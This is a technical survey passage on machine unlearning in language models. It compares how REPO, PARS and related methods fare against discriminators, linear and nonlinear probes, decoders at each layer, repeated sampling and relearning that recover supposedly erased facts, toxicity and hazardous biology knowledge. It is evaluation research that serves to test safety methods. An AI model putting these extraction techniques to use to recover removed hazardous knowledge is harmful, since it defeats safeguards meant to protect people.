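If the rows of the output head's weight matrix $W$ have length 2 or less, two hidden states whose difference $\Delta h$ has length 0.1 produce logits that each differ by at most 0.2, and with rows of length 20 the limit is 2. If the model normalises states before the head, $\Delta h$ is the difference after normalisation. The discriminator's loss doesn't contain $W$, so it gives no extra weight to the directions that affect the output most.

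### Matched populations, mismatched prompts

Let $p_f$ and $p_r$ again be the distributions of hidden states on forget and retain text, pooled over all prompts. If the model draws one token from a randomly chosen forget state, that token has the distribution

$$q_f = \int \mathrm{softmax}(Wh+b)\,p_f(h)\,dh,$$

and $q_r$ is the same average over retain states. The data-processing inequality then gives

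$$\mathrm{JSD}(q_f, q_r) \le \mathrm{JSD}(p_f, p_r).$$

Applying the same process to two populations cannot make them easier to tell apart. In *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) prove this for any mapping applied to both domains, including a random one such as drawing a token.

In the two-cell example from the derivation of the discriminator's loss, 80% of forget states and 20% of retain states fell into the first cell, and the divergence was 0.193 nats. Suppose the head gives insults a probability of 0.3 in the first cell and 0.05 in the second. The average probability of an insult is 0.25 on forget text and 0.10 on retain text, and the divergence between the averages is only 0.02 nats. If training gives forget and retain states the same distribution over the cells, the averages become equal too.

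REPO's argument therefore holds for averages, but it can fail for a single prompt. Take one prompt about football and one about baking. From state $u$, the model predicts "goal" with probability 0.8 and "oven" with probability 0.1. From state $v$, the two probabilities are the other way round. Suppose training has led to these states:

| | Benign continuation | Toxic continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Football prompt | $u$ | $v$ |
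| Baking prompt | $v$ | $u$ |

Both populations are half $u$ and half $v$, so no discriminator can beat chance. Each word also has the same average probability, 0.45, in both populations. But after toxic text about football, the model predicts words about baking. For either prompt, the divergence between the predictions on benign and toxic text is $0.7\log 8$, or 1.46 nats.

This example is a deduction from REPO's loss, and no one has observed such a failure. A complete swap is unlikely, because the same weights process football words in both texts and would have to learn to switch topics whenever the text turns toxic. A milder mismatch is more plausible. For example, toxic states might end up among typical benign states regardless of their topic. A discriminator that also received the prompt's hidden state could detect the swap, because the football prompt would be paired with $v$ only in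 toxic text.

A swap would do little to bring toxicity back, because if the populations of hidden states match, states that lead to insults are as rare after toxic text as after benign text. But the continuation would fit its prompt less well.

The problem is more serious for facts. In the earlier example with the answers 2004 and 2005, a decoder could recover the right year even though the populations matched. The model's own head is such a decoder, so the model could answer both forget questions correctly while the discriminator stayed at chance.

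Zhao and colleagues published a similar counterexample for domain adaptation. Inputs in one domain lie between $-1$ and 0, with label 0 in the lower half and label 1 in the upper half. Inputs in the other domain lie between 1 and 2, with the labels reversed. A classifier that gives label 1 to everything between $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac32$ and label 0 elsewhere makes no mistakes. Suppose a network shifts both domains onto the interval from 0 to 1. The two populations then match exactly, but every point has label 0 in one domain and label 1 in the other. Any classifier is therefore wrong about each point in exactly one domain, so its two error rates add up to 1.

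They also trained networks with gradient reversal to recognise digits across three datasets. Accuracy on the new domain rose for fewer than ten iterations and then slowly fell, while accuracy on the labelled domain kept improving. They attribute the fall to digits occurring at different frequencies in each dataset. Matching the hidden states makes the network predict each digit at the same frequency in both domains, which can't be right for both when the true frequencies differ.

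In domain adaptation this forced error is a defect, but unlearning can use it. Toxic text contains more insults than benign text, and a model with matched states can't predict the right frequency of insults for both. The anchoring loss keeps the predictions on benign text from changing, so the error should fall on toxic text. This reasoning applies only to overall word frequencies, and most words in a toxic text are ordinary.

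REPO's measured effect on predictions fits this account. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues report that GPT-2 small's perplexity on toxic continuations rose from 18.1 to 70.8, while its perplexity on benign ones stayed about the same. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a typical token of toxic text became about a quarter as probable. RMU, which uses a random target, raised toxic perplexity to about 2,080 and produced largely unintelligible text on toxic prompts, so the output evidently depends on where a method moves the states.

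Higher perplexity shows that the toxic words became less likely, but it doesn't show that the model now predicts what it would predict after benign text. The REPO paper doesn't report a direct test of this, which would compare the model's next-token distributions on the toxic and benign continuations of the same prompt.

### Single states and whole sequences

REPO's discriminator classifies each token's state separately, so it can't detect differences in how the states of a text combine. Suppose each state is either $a$ or $b$. In a benign text of two tokens, both states are $a$ or both are $b$, with equal probability. In a toxic text, one state is $a$ and the other is $b$, in either order. A single state is $a$ half the time in both sets, so the discriminator can do no better than chance. A classifier that received both states together could distinguish the two sets perfectly.

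In the same way, the output probabilities of whole passages can differ even when the average probabilities at each position match. If the head gives a certain word a probability of 0.9 from $a$ and 0.1 from $b$, the word's average probability is 0.5 at each position in both sets. But the chance of drawing it at both positions is $\tfrac12(0.81+0.01) = 0.41$ on benign text and only 0.09 on toxic text.

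Each prediction depends only on the current token's state in the last layer, so matching the states there makes at least the average predictions match. A discriminator at an earlier layer can't guarantee even that, because later attention layers combine the states of different tokens. One of these layers could compare two tokens' states and mark the texts in which they differ, making the toxic texts distinguishable again in the last layer. To rule this out, the whole sequence of states up to each token would have to match, since the later layers use all of it.

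Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues' design allows a discriminator at any layer, but in their experiments they put it at the last layer. This makes the link to the output as direct as possible, but a match at one token doesn't ensure a match at the next, so training has to produce one at every position. In a transformer, only the output head uses the last layer's states. When the model processes the next token, its attention layers use the earlier tokens' states from lower layers, where the toxic and benign texts may still differ.

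### Text from the dataset and text from the model

During training, the discriminator receives states from fixed continuations in the dataset. When the model generates text, it continues from tokens it has sampled, and after a few tokens the text rarely appears in the training data. Whether the states still match on such text depends on how well the training generalises, and there is no theoretical guarantee that it will.

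Even on the training prompts, the loss leaves one part of the behaviour alone. The probability of a continuation $y$ of a prompt $x$ is

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi(y_1 \mid x)\prod_{t\ge 2}\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

The prompt's states are the same in both sequences, so neither of REPO's losses trains the model to change its prediction of the first token, $y_1$. The anchoring loss also preserves the original predictions at every later position in the benign text. By this reasoning, a model that matched the states perfectly and had a perfect anchoring loss would start toxic passages as often as before, but would be less likely to continue them.

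A toy calculation shows how much difference this makes. Suppose an offensive word follows an inoffensive one with probability 0.01 and follows another offensive word with probability 0.8. In the long run, the share of offensive words is

$$\frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.2} \approx 4.8\%.$$

If matching lowers the probability of an offensive word after toxic text from 0.8 to 0.01, the same as after benign text, the share of offensive words falls to 1%. But a 20-word passage that begins after benign text still has an 18% chance of containing at least one offensive word, as it did before matching.

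REPO lowered GPT-2 small's toxicity score by about two thirds on forget prompts but barely changed it on retain prompts. A method that shortens toxic passages without preventing them would produce this pattern, although the score on retain prompts was already too low to fall much.

The drop in toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts may mean that REPO's effect generalises, making the first offensive word less likely too. An average toxicity score can't distinguish this effect from shorter toxic passages, but counting how often a benign prompt leads to a first offensive word would.

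### What the output can hide

Matching output distributions do not guarantee matching hidden states either. If adding a vector to the hidden state raises every logit by the same amount, the softmax cancels the change and the probabilities stay the same.

Reisizadeh and colleagues build a theorem on this fact to motivate PARS. Let $R$ be the last layer's state, $Z$ the token that the model draws, $C$ the text so far, and $S$ the sensitive content, such as the answer to a forget question. They call a direction $v$ of length 1 $\varepsilon$-insensitive if moving the state one unit along $v$ changes every logit by the same amount $\lambda$, give or take $\varepsilon$:

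$$\min_\lambda \max_i \big|(Wv)_i - \lambda\big| \le \varepsilon.$$

The state's position along $v$ is the sum of its overall average, an offset $\mu_S$ that depends on the sensitive content, and a remainder $\zeta$. The rest of the state's variation, at right angles to $v$, is $\xi$. The theorem assumes that $\zeta$ has a normal distribution with variance $\tau^2$, and that $\zeta$ and $\xi$ are together independent of $C$ and $S$. Under these assumptions,

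$$I(S;R) \ge \tfrac12\log\!\left(1+\frac{N(\mu_S)}{\tau^2}\right), \qquad I(S;Z\mid C) \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu_S).$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, and $N$ is the entropy power, a measure of spread that equals the variance for a normal distribution and is less than the variance for any other distribution.

The lower bound follows from considering only the state's position along $v$, which can't hold more information than the whole state. That position is the sum of a signal $\mu_S$ and independent noise $\zeta$. The entropy power inequality gives a minimum spread for this sum, and hence a minimum for how far its spread exceeds that of the noise alone. For the upper bound, the logits for two values $s$ and $s'$ of the sensitive content differ by at most $\varepsilon|\mu_s-\mu_{s'}|$, apart from a common shift, so the divergence between the outputs is at most $\tfrac12\varepsilon^2(\mu_s-\mu_{s'})^2$.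 Averaging this bound over independent pairs of values replaces the squared difference with twice the variance of $\mu_S$.

Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\mu_S$ is normal with variance 4, and the noise has variance 1. One sampled token then contains at most $0.0001 \times 4 = 0.0004$ nats of information about the sensitive content, while the hidden state contains at least $\tfrac12\log 5 \approx 0.80$ nats.

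The theorem shows that such a gap is possible, not that trained models have one. Reisizadeh and colleagues take their probing results as evidence that unlearning works mainly by making the head insensitive, but they don't report $\varepsilon$ for any trained head. The decoder that recovered the year of the stag party from LLaMA2-7B used hidden states from layer 28, and three more transformer layers come between that layer and the head. Those layers could have removed the answer even if the head was sensitive to every direction.

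The assumptions are also hard to reconcile with the model in the same paper, where the state is a fixed function of the text, $R = f(C)$. The remainder $\zeta$ is then determined by $C$ and $S$, so it can be independent of them only if it is constant, which contradicts its positive variance. The drawn token would also depend on $S$ only through $C$, which makes $I(S;Z\mid C)$ zero for any head, sensitive or not. The theorem therefore needs another source of randomness. The lower bound also becomes zero if the answers are discrete, such as years, because $\mu_S$ is then discrete too and has zero entropy power. The paper mentions neither problem, but both follow from its definitions.

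The geometric idea doesn't depend on these assumptions. If the average state for the answer 2004 is at $-2$ along $v$ and the one for 2005 is at 2, again with normal noise of variance 1, a probe that checks only the sign picks the right year 97.7% of the time. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the logits of the two average states differ by at most 0.04 after removing the common shift. The divergence between their outputs is then at most 0.0008 nats, and by Nair's bound no token's probability differs by more than 0.02. A user who receives a few sampled answers would learn almost nothing, but someone with access to the exact logits could still detect the difference.

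### Comparing an unlearned model with a retrained one

A related question is whether two models with similar outputs, such as a retrained model and a successfully unlearned one, also have similar hidden states.

*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) starts from a known result. If two models give the same probabilities on every input, and a "diversity" condition holds, their last-layer hidden states differ only by an invertible linear transformation. The condition is that neither the hidden states nor the differences between the head's rows are confined to a smaller subspace. Nielsen and colleagues consider this easy to satisfy in GPT-2, which has about 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary and far fewer dimensions in its hidden states.

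If an unlearned model reproduced a retrained model's probabilities exactly on every text, a linear probe could therefore read the same information from both models' last layers, so the unlearned model's last layer would contain no additional hidden information. Diversity also rules out any direction with $\varepsilon = 0$, a case that Reisizadeh and colleagues use to argue that leakage at the output can vanish entirely. Such a direction would have the same dot product with every row of the head, so it would be orthogonal to every difference between rows. Information in the last layer can thus be very faint in the logits, but not completely absent.

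Approximate equality in KL divergence gives no such guarantee. Nielsen and colleagues prove that two models can have an arbitrarily small divergence while no linear transformation relates their hidden states. In their construction, each label has a row of length $\rho$ in the head, and the states for that label cluster near the row. The second model assigns the same rows to different labels and moves the clusters accordingly, so neighbouring labels in the first model can be far apart in the second. As $\rho$ grows, both models put nearly all the probability on the same label. In a simulation, raising $\rho$ from 3 to 18 lowered the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001 nats. The mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when the states are linear transformations of each other, never exceeded 0.001.

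The mechanism also seems to occur in trained networks. In one image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the cluster for trucks lay between those for cars and ships, and in another it lay between those for cars and horses. The two networks had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, and a canonical correlation of 0.55. But the divergence between their output distributions was about 1.1 nats, so the example shows similar performance more than similar outputs. The networks also had only two-dimensional hidden states, which leave unusually little room for arranging the clusters.

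KL divergence can be small despite such differences because it gives little weight to improbable tokens. Suppose a forget token has a probability of one in a million in one model and one in a billion in another, and the two models otherwise agree. The divergence is about 0.000006 nats, although the token's logit relative to the others differs by 6.9. Unlearning makes forget text improbable, so differences between an unlearned and a retrained model could easily lie in this range.

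In a later paper, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, show that a different measure does give a guarantee. Let $u(x)$ and $u'(x)$ be the two models' logits on input $x$, each shifted to have an average of zero. The squared logit distance is

$$d^2 = \mathbb{E}_x\,\|u(x)-u'(x)\|^2.$$

If the hidden states have $m$ dimensions, the mean canonical correlation between them is at least

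$$1 - \frac{d^2}{m\,\mu_m},$$

where $\mu_m$ is the $m$-th largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of the first model's logits. With 1,000 dimensions, $\mu_m = 0.1$ and $d^2 = 10$, the correlation is at least 0.9.

The guarantee weakens when $\mu_m$ is small, which happens if the logits hardly change when the hidden state moves in some direction. Reisizadeh and colleagues place the hidden information in this kind of direction, so the two results are compatible. Logit distance can still be much more sensitive than KL divergence, because it adds up changes across the vocabulary. In the example with two years, differences of 0.04 on each of 32,000 tokens could give a logit distance of up to 7.2, although the KL divergence is at most 0.0008 nats.

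A small KL divergence does imply a small logit distance if no probability is too low, but Nielsen and colleagues show that this is of little practical use. If every probability in both models is at least $\tau$, and $\tau$ is below one third, then

$$d^2 \le \frac{4(\log\tau)^2}{\tau}\,\mathrm{KL}.$$

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, $\tau$ is at most 1/50,000. Even at that maximum, a divergence of 0.01 nats guarantees only that $d^2$ is below about 234,000.

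They tested the difference by training image classifiers to imitate a "teacher" network. On pictures of birds, a linear probe on the teacher's hidden states identified a visual attribute, such as crest colour, with 92% accuracy. A student trained with KL divergence named the species slightly more accurately than the teacher, but a probe on its hidden states identified the attribute only 6% of the time, compared with 3% for guessing. For a student trained to match the teacher's logits, the probe's accuracy was 75%. The comparison is imperfect because the students trained on logits also ended up closer to the teacher in KL divergence. Still, the KL-trained student shows that a model can predict well even when its hidden states lack information found in the teacher's, which is the opposite of the leakage that worries Reisizadeh and colleagues.

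REPO's anchoring loss is a KL divergence from the original model, so it constrains predictions on benign text much more tightly than the hidden states that produce them. A loss on logit distance would constrain both, but it would also make the model preserve the logits of improbable tokens, which may be mostly noise. In both papers, Nielsen and colleagues experimented on images and synthetic data and left tests on language models to future work.

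## What can stay in the hidden states when the discriminator fails

REPO's argument requires the hidden states on toxic and benign text to match, but the only evidence of this during training is that the discriminator does no better than guessing. The discriminator may fail because the states match, but it may also fail because it is too small to detect the remaining difference, lags behind a model that keeps changing, or doesn't receive the layer where the difference lies.

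### A difference that a linear discriminator misses

Suppose a hidden state is a single number. Forget text produces 2 and −2 equally often, and retain text produces 0.5 and −0.5 equally often. The two sets have no value in common, so their Jensen–Shannon divergence is $\log 2$, the maximum. A linear discriminator computes $q = \sigma(wh+b)$. Because both sets average 0, its loss is lowest at $w = b = 0$, where it outputs one half for every state and has a loss of 0.693. The gradient it passes back to the model is proportional to $w$, so it is zero. A discriminator that can compute $h^2$ maps every forget state to 4 and every retain state to 0.25, and separates them without error.

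The model's output head can also use this difference, because the softmax is nonlinear even though the logits are linear in $h$. Suppose the head gives three tokens the logits $h$, $-h$ and 1. The third token then has a probability of 0.27 after forget text and 0.55 after retain text.

Research on concept erasure, which removes an attribute such as gender from hidden states, shows what a linear discriminator can achieve. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear predictor beats a constant guess under any convex loss if and only if every class has the same average state. One direction follows from Jensen's inequality, because a linear predictor's average loss on a class is at least its loss at the class average. If the averages coincide, a constant guess therefore does just as well. The theorem doesn't limit accuracy, and in the example a threshold at 1 classifies 75% of the states correctly. Training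 won't settle on that threshold, though, because cross-entropy penalises the confident errors at −2 too heavily.

The same paper gives a formula that makes the averages equal without any adversary. For two classes, it reduces to

$$r(h) = h - \delta\,\frac{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta},$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $\delta$ the difference between the class averages and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of the states. Of all affine edits that equalise the averages, this one changes the states least in mean squared distance. It avoids the oscillation and lag of adversarial training, and a procedure called concept scrubbing applies it to every layer in turn. But in the example $\delta$ is zero, so the method would change nothing. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) adds that the guarantee holds for the data used to fit the edit and not automatically for new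 data. The edit also leaves the model's weights alone, so anyone who has the weights could skip it.

Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues tested how much a nonlinear discriminator adds to REPO. They trained GPT-2 small once with a linear discriminator and once with the usual two-layer network, keeping everything else the same.

| Discriminator | Toxicity on forget prompts | Toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts |
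|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.281 | 0.512 |
| One layer (linear) | 0.136 | 0.240 |
| Two layers | 0.102 | 0.191 |

The linear discriminator achieves more than four fifths of the reduction in toxicity on both sets of prompts. This may be because equal average hidden states give equal average logits, apart from the effect of GPT-2's normalisation before the head. The second layer still matters for REPO's ranking, because with a linear discriminator REPO scores about the same as NPO on this model. The comparison stops at 16 hidden units and doesn't report how much results vary between runs. It also measures only toxicity, so it doesn't show what either discriminator left in the hidden states.

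### What a small discriminator can certify

A nonlinear discriminator has limits too. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, compared a distribution with a finite set of $m$ samples drawn from it. For a Gaussian in many dimensions, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two is $\log 2$, because a perfect discriminator could memorise the list of samples. But for a discriminator with $p$ weights, the average outputs on the two differ by at most $\varepsilon$ once

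$$m \gtrsim \frac{p\log(p/\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

up to constants that depend on how smooth the discriminator is. Showing it more examples doesn't help, because its size is what limits it. The discriminator's loss can therefore suggest a divergence near zero when the true value is at its maximum.

The same analysis also shows that if the best discriminator of a given size fails on that many samples from each set, no discriminator of that size will do much better on new samples. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that, in practice, the discriminator also needs an architecture that can represent the features that matter.

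REPO's discriminator for GPT-2 small has 768 inputs and 16 hidden units, or about 12,000 weights. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and constants of 1, the formula gives a requirement of about 14 million samples. To reach that number, the 24,576 toxic continuations would have to average almost 600 tokens each, and tokens from the same text aren't independent samples. The real constants could be larger or smaller, but the theorem is little reassurance about REPO. It also assumes that training found the best discriminator of its size, which often doesn't happen.

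### A new classifier of the same size

The best-known evidence of this comes from fairness research. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained small recurrent networks on tweets. The tasks included predicting whether a tweet had contained a positive or negative emoji and whether it mentioned another user. An adversary, connected through a gradient reversal layer, was trained to predict the writer's race, gender or age from the hidden state. The race labels came from a method that used dialect and location.

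In the experiment on emojis and race, the adversary's accuracy fell to 49.0% after 50 epochs (chance is 50%). Elazar and Goldberg then froze the network and trained a new classifier on its hidden states. The new classifier had the same architecture as the adversary and used the same data, but reached 56.0% accuracy. The table compares new classifiers on networks trained with and without an adversary.

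| Task and attribute | New classifier's accuracy without adversarial training | With adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Emoji, race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training removed more than half of the excess over chance in the first row, but only about a sixth for gender. The new classifier was no larger than the adversary, so size can't explain the gap. A likelier explanation is that the adversary had to train on hidden states that changed at every step, while the new classifier could train on fixed ones until it converged.

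New classifiers also recovered the attributes from the tweets used in adversarial training, so overfitting doesn't explain the gap either. On 166,000 tweets that the network had never processed, accuracy on emojis and race rose to 59.7%.

Strengthening the adversary helped only sometimes. Elazar and Goldberg widened its hidden layer from 300 units to as many as 8,000, but this didn't reduce the leakage of race in the emoji task. Restarting the adversary at intervals or giving it more layers didn't help either. Using five adversaries at once lowered the new classifier's accuracy from 56.0% to 54.8%, but with ten the network could no longer learn its main task.

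They also found that the tweets which consistently revealed their author's race contained rarer words, and suggested that these words had received too few updates. REPO could have the same weakness with rare insults. Its discriminator, like theirs, trains alongside a changing model, so the discriminator's final accuracy would not be enough to show that the hidden states match.

### Erasing nonlinear traces without an adversary

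Recent work on concept erasure tries to avoid the adversary's weaknesses by measuring statistical dependence directly. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, report that nonlinear classifiers can still partly recover attributes after earlier linear, kernel-based and adversarial erasure. Their method, Obliviator, minimises the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). For $n$ examples, the usual estimate is

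$$\frac{1}{n^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(KHLH),$$

where $K$ holds the similarity of every pair of hidden states, $L$ the similarity of their labels, and $H$ subtracts the averages. HSIC adds up squared covariances between many functions of the state and many functions of the label. In the example with states at ±2 and ±0.5, $h$ has no covariance with the label, but $h^2$ has a covariance of 0.94 if the labels are 0 and 1. With suitable similarity functions, the exact HSIC is zero only if state and label are independent.

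A finite sample can't establish independence exactly. Akbari and colleagues use only smooth functions, because sharply peaked ones can show a spurious dependence in any finite sample. A real difference that only a sharply peaked function detects could therefore go unnoticed, as it could with a small discriminator.

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, add a guarantee about what information remains after erasure. Their encoder turns a hidden state $X$ into an erased state $Z$, and a decoder is trained to reconstruct $X$ from $Z$ and the concept label $C$. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a multiple of the HSIC between $Z$ and $C$. If reconstruction is perfect and $Z$ is independent of $C$, no classifier can recover the concept from $Z$, and no other erased state independent of $C$ retains more information about $X$.

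Simai and colleagues point out that training on finite data may not meet these conditions. The theorem also assumes that the concept is independent of everything else the state encodes. Toxicity probably violates this assumption, since some topics attract more insults than others. A state that preserves the topic then contains some information about toxicity. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) called the general problem largely open, and the newer results still don't show that the theorem's guarantee holds for a trained network.

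Like LEACE, these methods transform the states of a pretrained model and leave its weights unchanged. For unlearning, a penalty based on HSIC would have to act on the language model during training, as REPO's discriminator does.

### PARS's decoders at every layer

Reisizadeh and colleagues tested unlearned language models with decoders trained after unlearning. For each layer, they copied the unlearned model's output head and trained the copy to produce the forget answers from that layer's hidden states. They trained on 80% of the forget examples and computed the loss only on answer tokens. They trained for at most 50 epochs, stopping early after three epochs without improvement. Each decoder then generated answers for the other 20%.

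| Benchmark | Model | Unlearning methods | What the decoder generates | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct | NPO, SimNPO, RMU | Answers to 400 questions about 20 authors | Whether the answer entails the correct one, according to a second model |
| MUSE, news | LLaMA2-7B | GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO, SAM, SURE | Continuations of 100 articles; answers to 100 questions | Overlap with the true text |
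| WMDP, biology | Zephyr-7B | GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO, RMU | Free-form answers to rewritten multiple-choice questions | Grade from a language model |

GradDiff combines gradient ascent on forget text with ordinary training on retain text. SimNPO is a simplified version of NPO, and SAM here means NPO with sharpness-aware minimization. SURE is a method by Zhang and colleagues, unrelated to the image-classifier method of the same name.

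On TOFU, the decoders recovered more than appeared in the model's own output for almost every method. On WMDP, the outputs of GradDiff, NPO and SimNPO received grades near the bottom of the scale, yet the decoders produced substantial hazardous content. On MUSE, the decoders recovered article text from several layers, and decoders applied to the final layers answered questions better than the models did.

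The contrast between hidden states and output is weaker on MUSE than Reisizadeh and colleagues suggest. They describe all the outputs as nearly free of verbatim text, but their results include overlap scores of 22.5 for GradDiff and 13.9 for SimNPO, compared with 56.3 before unlearning. Only NPO, SAM and SURE score close to zero. On the questions, every method's output still scored at least 38.7, compared with 63.7 before unlearning, so much of that knowledge was still present in the output.

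The result depends strongly on the probe. RMU, for example, had the lowest multiple-choice accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, at 31.2%, compared with 41.6% for SimNPO and 42.5% for NPO. Li and colleagues had also found that linear probes at different layers recovered little. But the decoders extracted considerably more from RMU's hidden states than from those of the other methods.

Reisizadeh and colleagues contrast generative probes with linear ones, but their generative probe is also a linear map followed by a softmax. It differs from a multiple-choice probe in task and size. A multiple-choice probe only has to rank four options at a single position, and unlearning can make it fail by disrupting that ranking. The generative probe chooses among all the tokens in the vocabulary at every position in the answer, and each token it generates becomes part of the input for the next. For Zephyr-7B,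 it has about 131 million weights, while a linear probe with four outputs needs about 16,000.

### How much the decoder learns from its own training

For LLaMA-3.2-1B, a decoder has about 262 million weights and trains on only 320 question-answer pairs. It starts from the model's own head, so it doesn't have to learn the vocabulary from scratch. Testing on held-out questions rules out simple memorisation, but the same authors may appear in both the training and held-out sets. If the split is random, about 16 of each author's 20 questions are in the training set, and their answers can help the decoder with the other four.

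Training can also teach the general pattern of the answers. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors. The model was released before TOFU existed, so it could not have known anything about these people beforehand, but its accuracy on other TOFU questions rose significantly. They conclude that TOFU contains spurious correlations, and recommend that evaluations add as little information to the model as possible. They updated the whole model instead of a separate decoder, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a decoder, but a decoder could exploit the same patterns.

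Reisizadeh and colleagues report no control decoder for a model that never trained on the forget set, either for the stag-party question or elsewhere in the study. Their "original" model trained on both the forget and retain sets, so it indicates how much the decoder recovers before unlearning but can't serve as that control. If a decoder answered 20% of questions from an unlearned model and 15% from one retrained without the forget set, only the 5-point difference would suggest leakage.

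TOFU and MUSE both come with retrained models, so this test would have been easy to run. For MUSE's news articles, the original LLaMA2-7B would also have worked, because Meta released it in July 2023 and the articles date from after August 2023. WMDP has no obvious equivalent to these models.

The missing control matters most in the last layer, where the decoder starts as a copy of the model's own linear head and receives the same hidden state. If the decoder produces more correct answers than the head, the difference comes entirely from the decoder's training. That training may have undone a suppression that unlearning built into the head, or it may have taught the decoder something new.

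This problem affects other parts of the study less. The exact wording of a news article is hard to guess from 80 other articles, although any fluent news text will overlap with it to some extent. Differences between unlearning methods are also informative because the decoders all trained on the same answers, so RMU's poor result on WMDP must come at least partly from its hidden states.

### Stronger probes for REPO and PARS

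Neither REPO nor PARS has been tested against a new probe stronger than its own adversary at every layer. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues criticise earlier detoxification methods because linear probes still find toxic directions in the resulting models' hidden states, but they don't run this test on REPO. They trained the probe that defines $W_{\text{toxic}}$ on the original model, and they don't report how accurate REPO's discriminator was at the end of training.

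A direct test would freeze the model after REPO, train linear and larger nonlinear classifiers on each of its layers, and try them on new prompts. The earlier layers are especially important to test because REPO's discriminator receives only the last layer and most of the measured changes are in the later ones. A probe that can still predict that toxic text will follow would be more telling than one that only detects toxic words in an early layer, since a model has to represent the words it reads even if REPO succeeded.

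For PARS, Reisizadeh and colleagues trained decoders after unlearning, but only on MUSE's news articles. They used the same kind of decoder as in the rest of the probing study, so the result gives little evidence about an adversary with more layers or one that combines the states of several tokens. On TOFU, they tested only PARS's outputs, including those after attacks and relearning.

Even a strong probe at every layer would leave part of the model untested. A language model stores facts in its weights and retrieves them as it processes a prompt, so if a hidden state lacks the answer, we know only that no layer up to that point has retrieved it. On LLaMA2-7B, PARS trains against decoders up to layer 30, but layer 31 could still retrieve the answer.

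## Behaviour that remains or returns after unlearning

Behavioural tests score a model's output, so they also cover layers that no probe has read. Some of the behaviour they find remains after unlearning and appears in responses to ordinary prompts, in one of many sampled answers, or as a trace in the model's probabilities. Other behaviour returns only when a tester fine-tunes the model, edits its hidden states as it runs, or searches for a prompt that elicits it.

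### What an ordinary user would still get

On RealToxicityPrompts, GPT-2 medium keeps about 40% of its original toxicity score after REPO, and Gemma-2B keeps about 44%. These scores are averages, so most continuations could be mildly toxic, or a few could be severely toxic. The REPO paper doesn't include a test that records the most toxic of many continuations for each prompt, which would distinguish the two cases.

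The PARS experiments did include repeated sampling, on both TOFU and MUSE's news articles. The TOFU scores below are percentages of answers that entail the correct one, except in the last column, which gives word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1.

| TOFU | One answer | Within 64 sampled answers | One answer after relearning | Overlap under adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
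| Original | 26.7 | 84.3 | – | 0.306 |
| GradDiff | 22.4 | 80.5 | 31.9 | 0.260 |
| NPO | 18.6 | 75.9 | 20.4 | 0.219 |
| SimNPO | 15.6 | 76.4 | 22.4 | 0.237 |
| RMU | 17.4 | 96.7 | 26.4 | 0.241 |
| PARS | 13.0 | 73.7 | 20.4 | 0.198 |

PARS has the lowest score in the first column, about half the original. With 64 sampled answers, its score is 73.7, only 2.2 points below NPO's. A small chance of a correct answer adds up quickly over many attempts. If each answer has a 2% chance of being right, the chance that at least one of 64 is right is

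$$1 - 0.98^{64} \approx 73\%.$$

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues introduced this measure in *Leak@k*. They found that after almost all existing unlearning methods, unlearned information reappears when answers are sampled randomly, even if the model's most probable answer no longer contains it.

A high score over 64 attempts can reflect lucky guesses as well as memory. RMU scores 96.7, well above the original model, which had trained on the answers. RMU may have made the model's responses more varied, giving it more chances to guess right. A retrained model would also guess some answers within 64 attempts, and without its score nobody can tell how much of PARS's 73.7 is leakage.

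For the news articles, all scores measure overlap with the true text or answer. The SURE row shows the unrelated language-model method by Zhang and colleagues, and SAM again means NPO with sharpness-aware minimization.

| MUSE, news | Verbatim recall | Answers to questions | Answers, within 64 samples | Verbatim recall after relearning | Answers after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.3 | 63.7 | 96.4 | – | – |
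| GradDiff | 22.5 | 53.4 | 93.2 | 73.2 | 57.1 |
| NPO | 0.3 | 41.3 | 90.9 | 41.5 | 50.1 |
| SimNPO | 13.9 | 47.1 | 92.0 | 78.9 | 52.7 |
| SURE (Zhang) | 0.0 | 38.7 | 88.7 | 39.5 | 49.5 |
| SAM | 0.0 | 42.3 | 83.3 | 41.3 | 50.1 |
| PARS | 0.9 | 40.1 | 80.6 | 26.8 | 45.3 |

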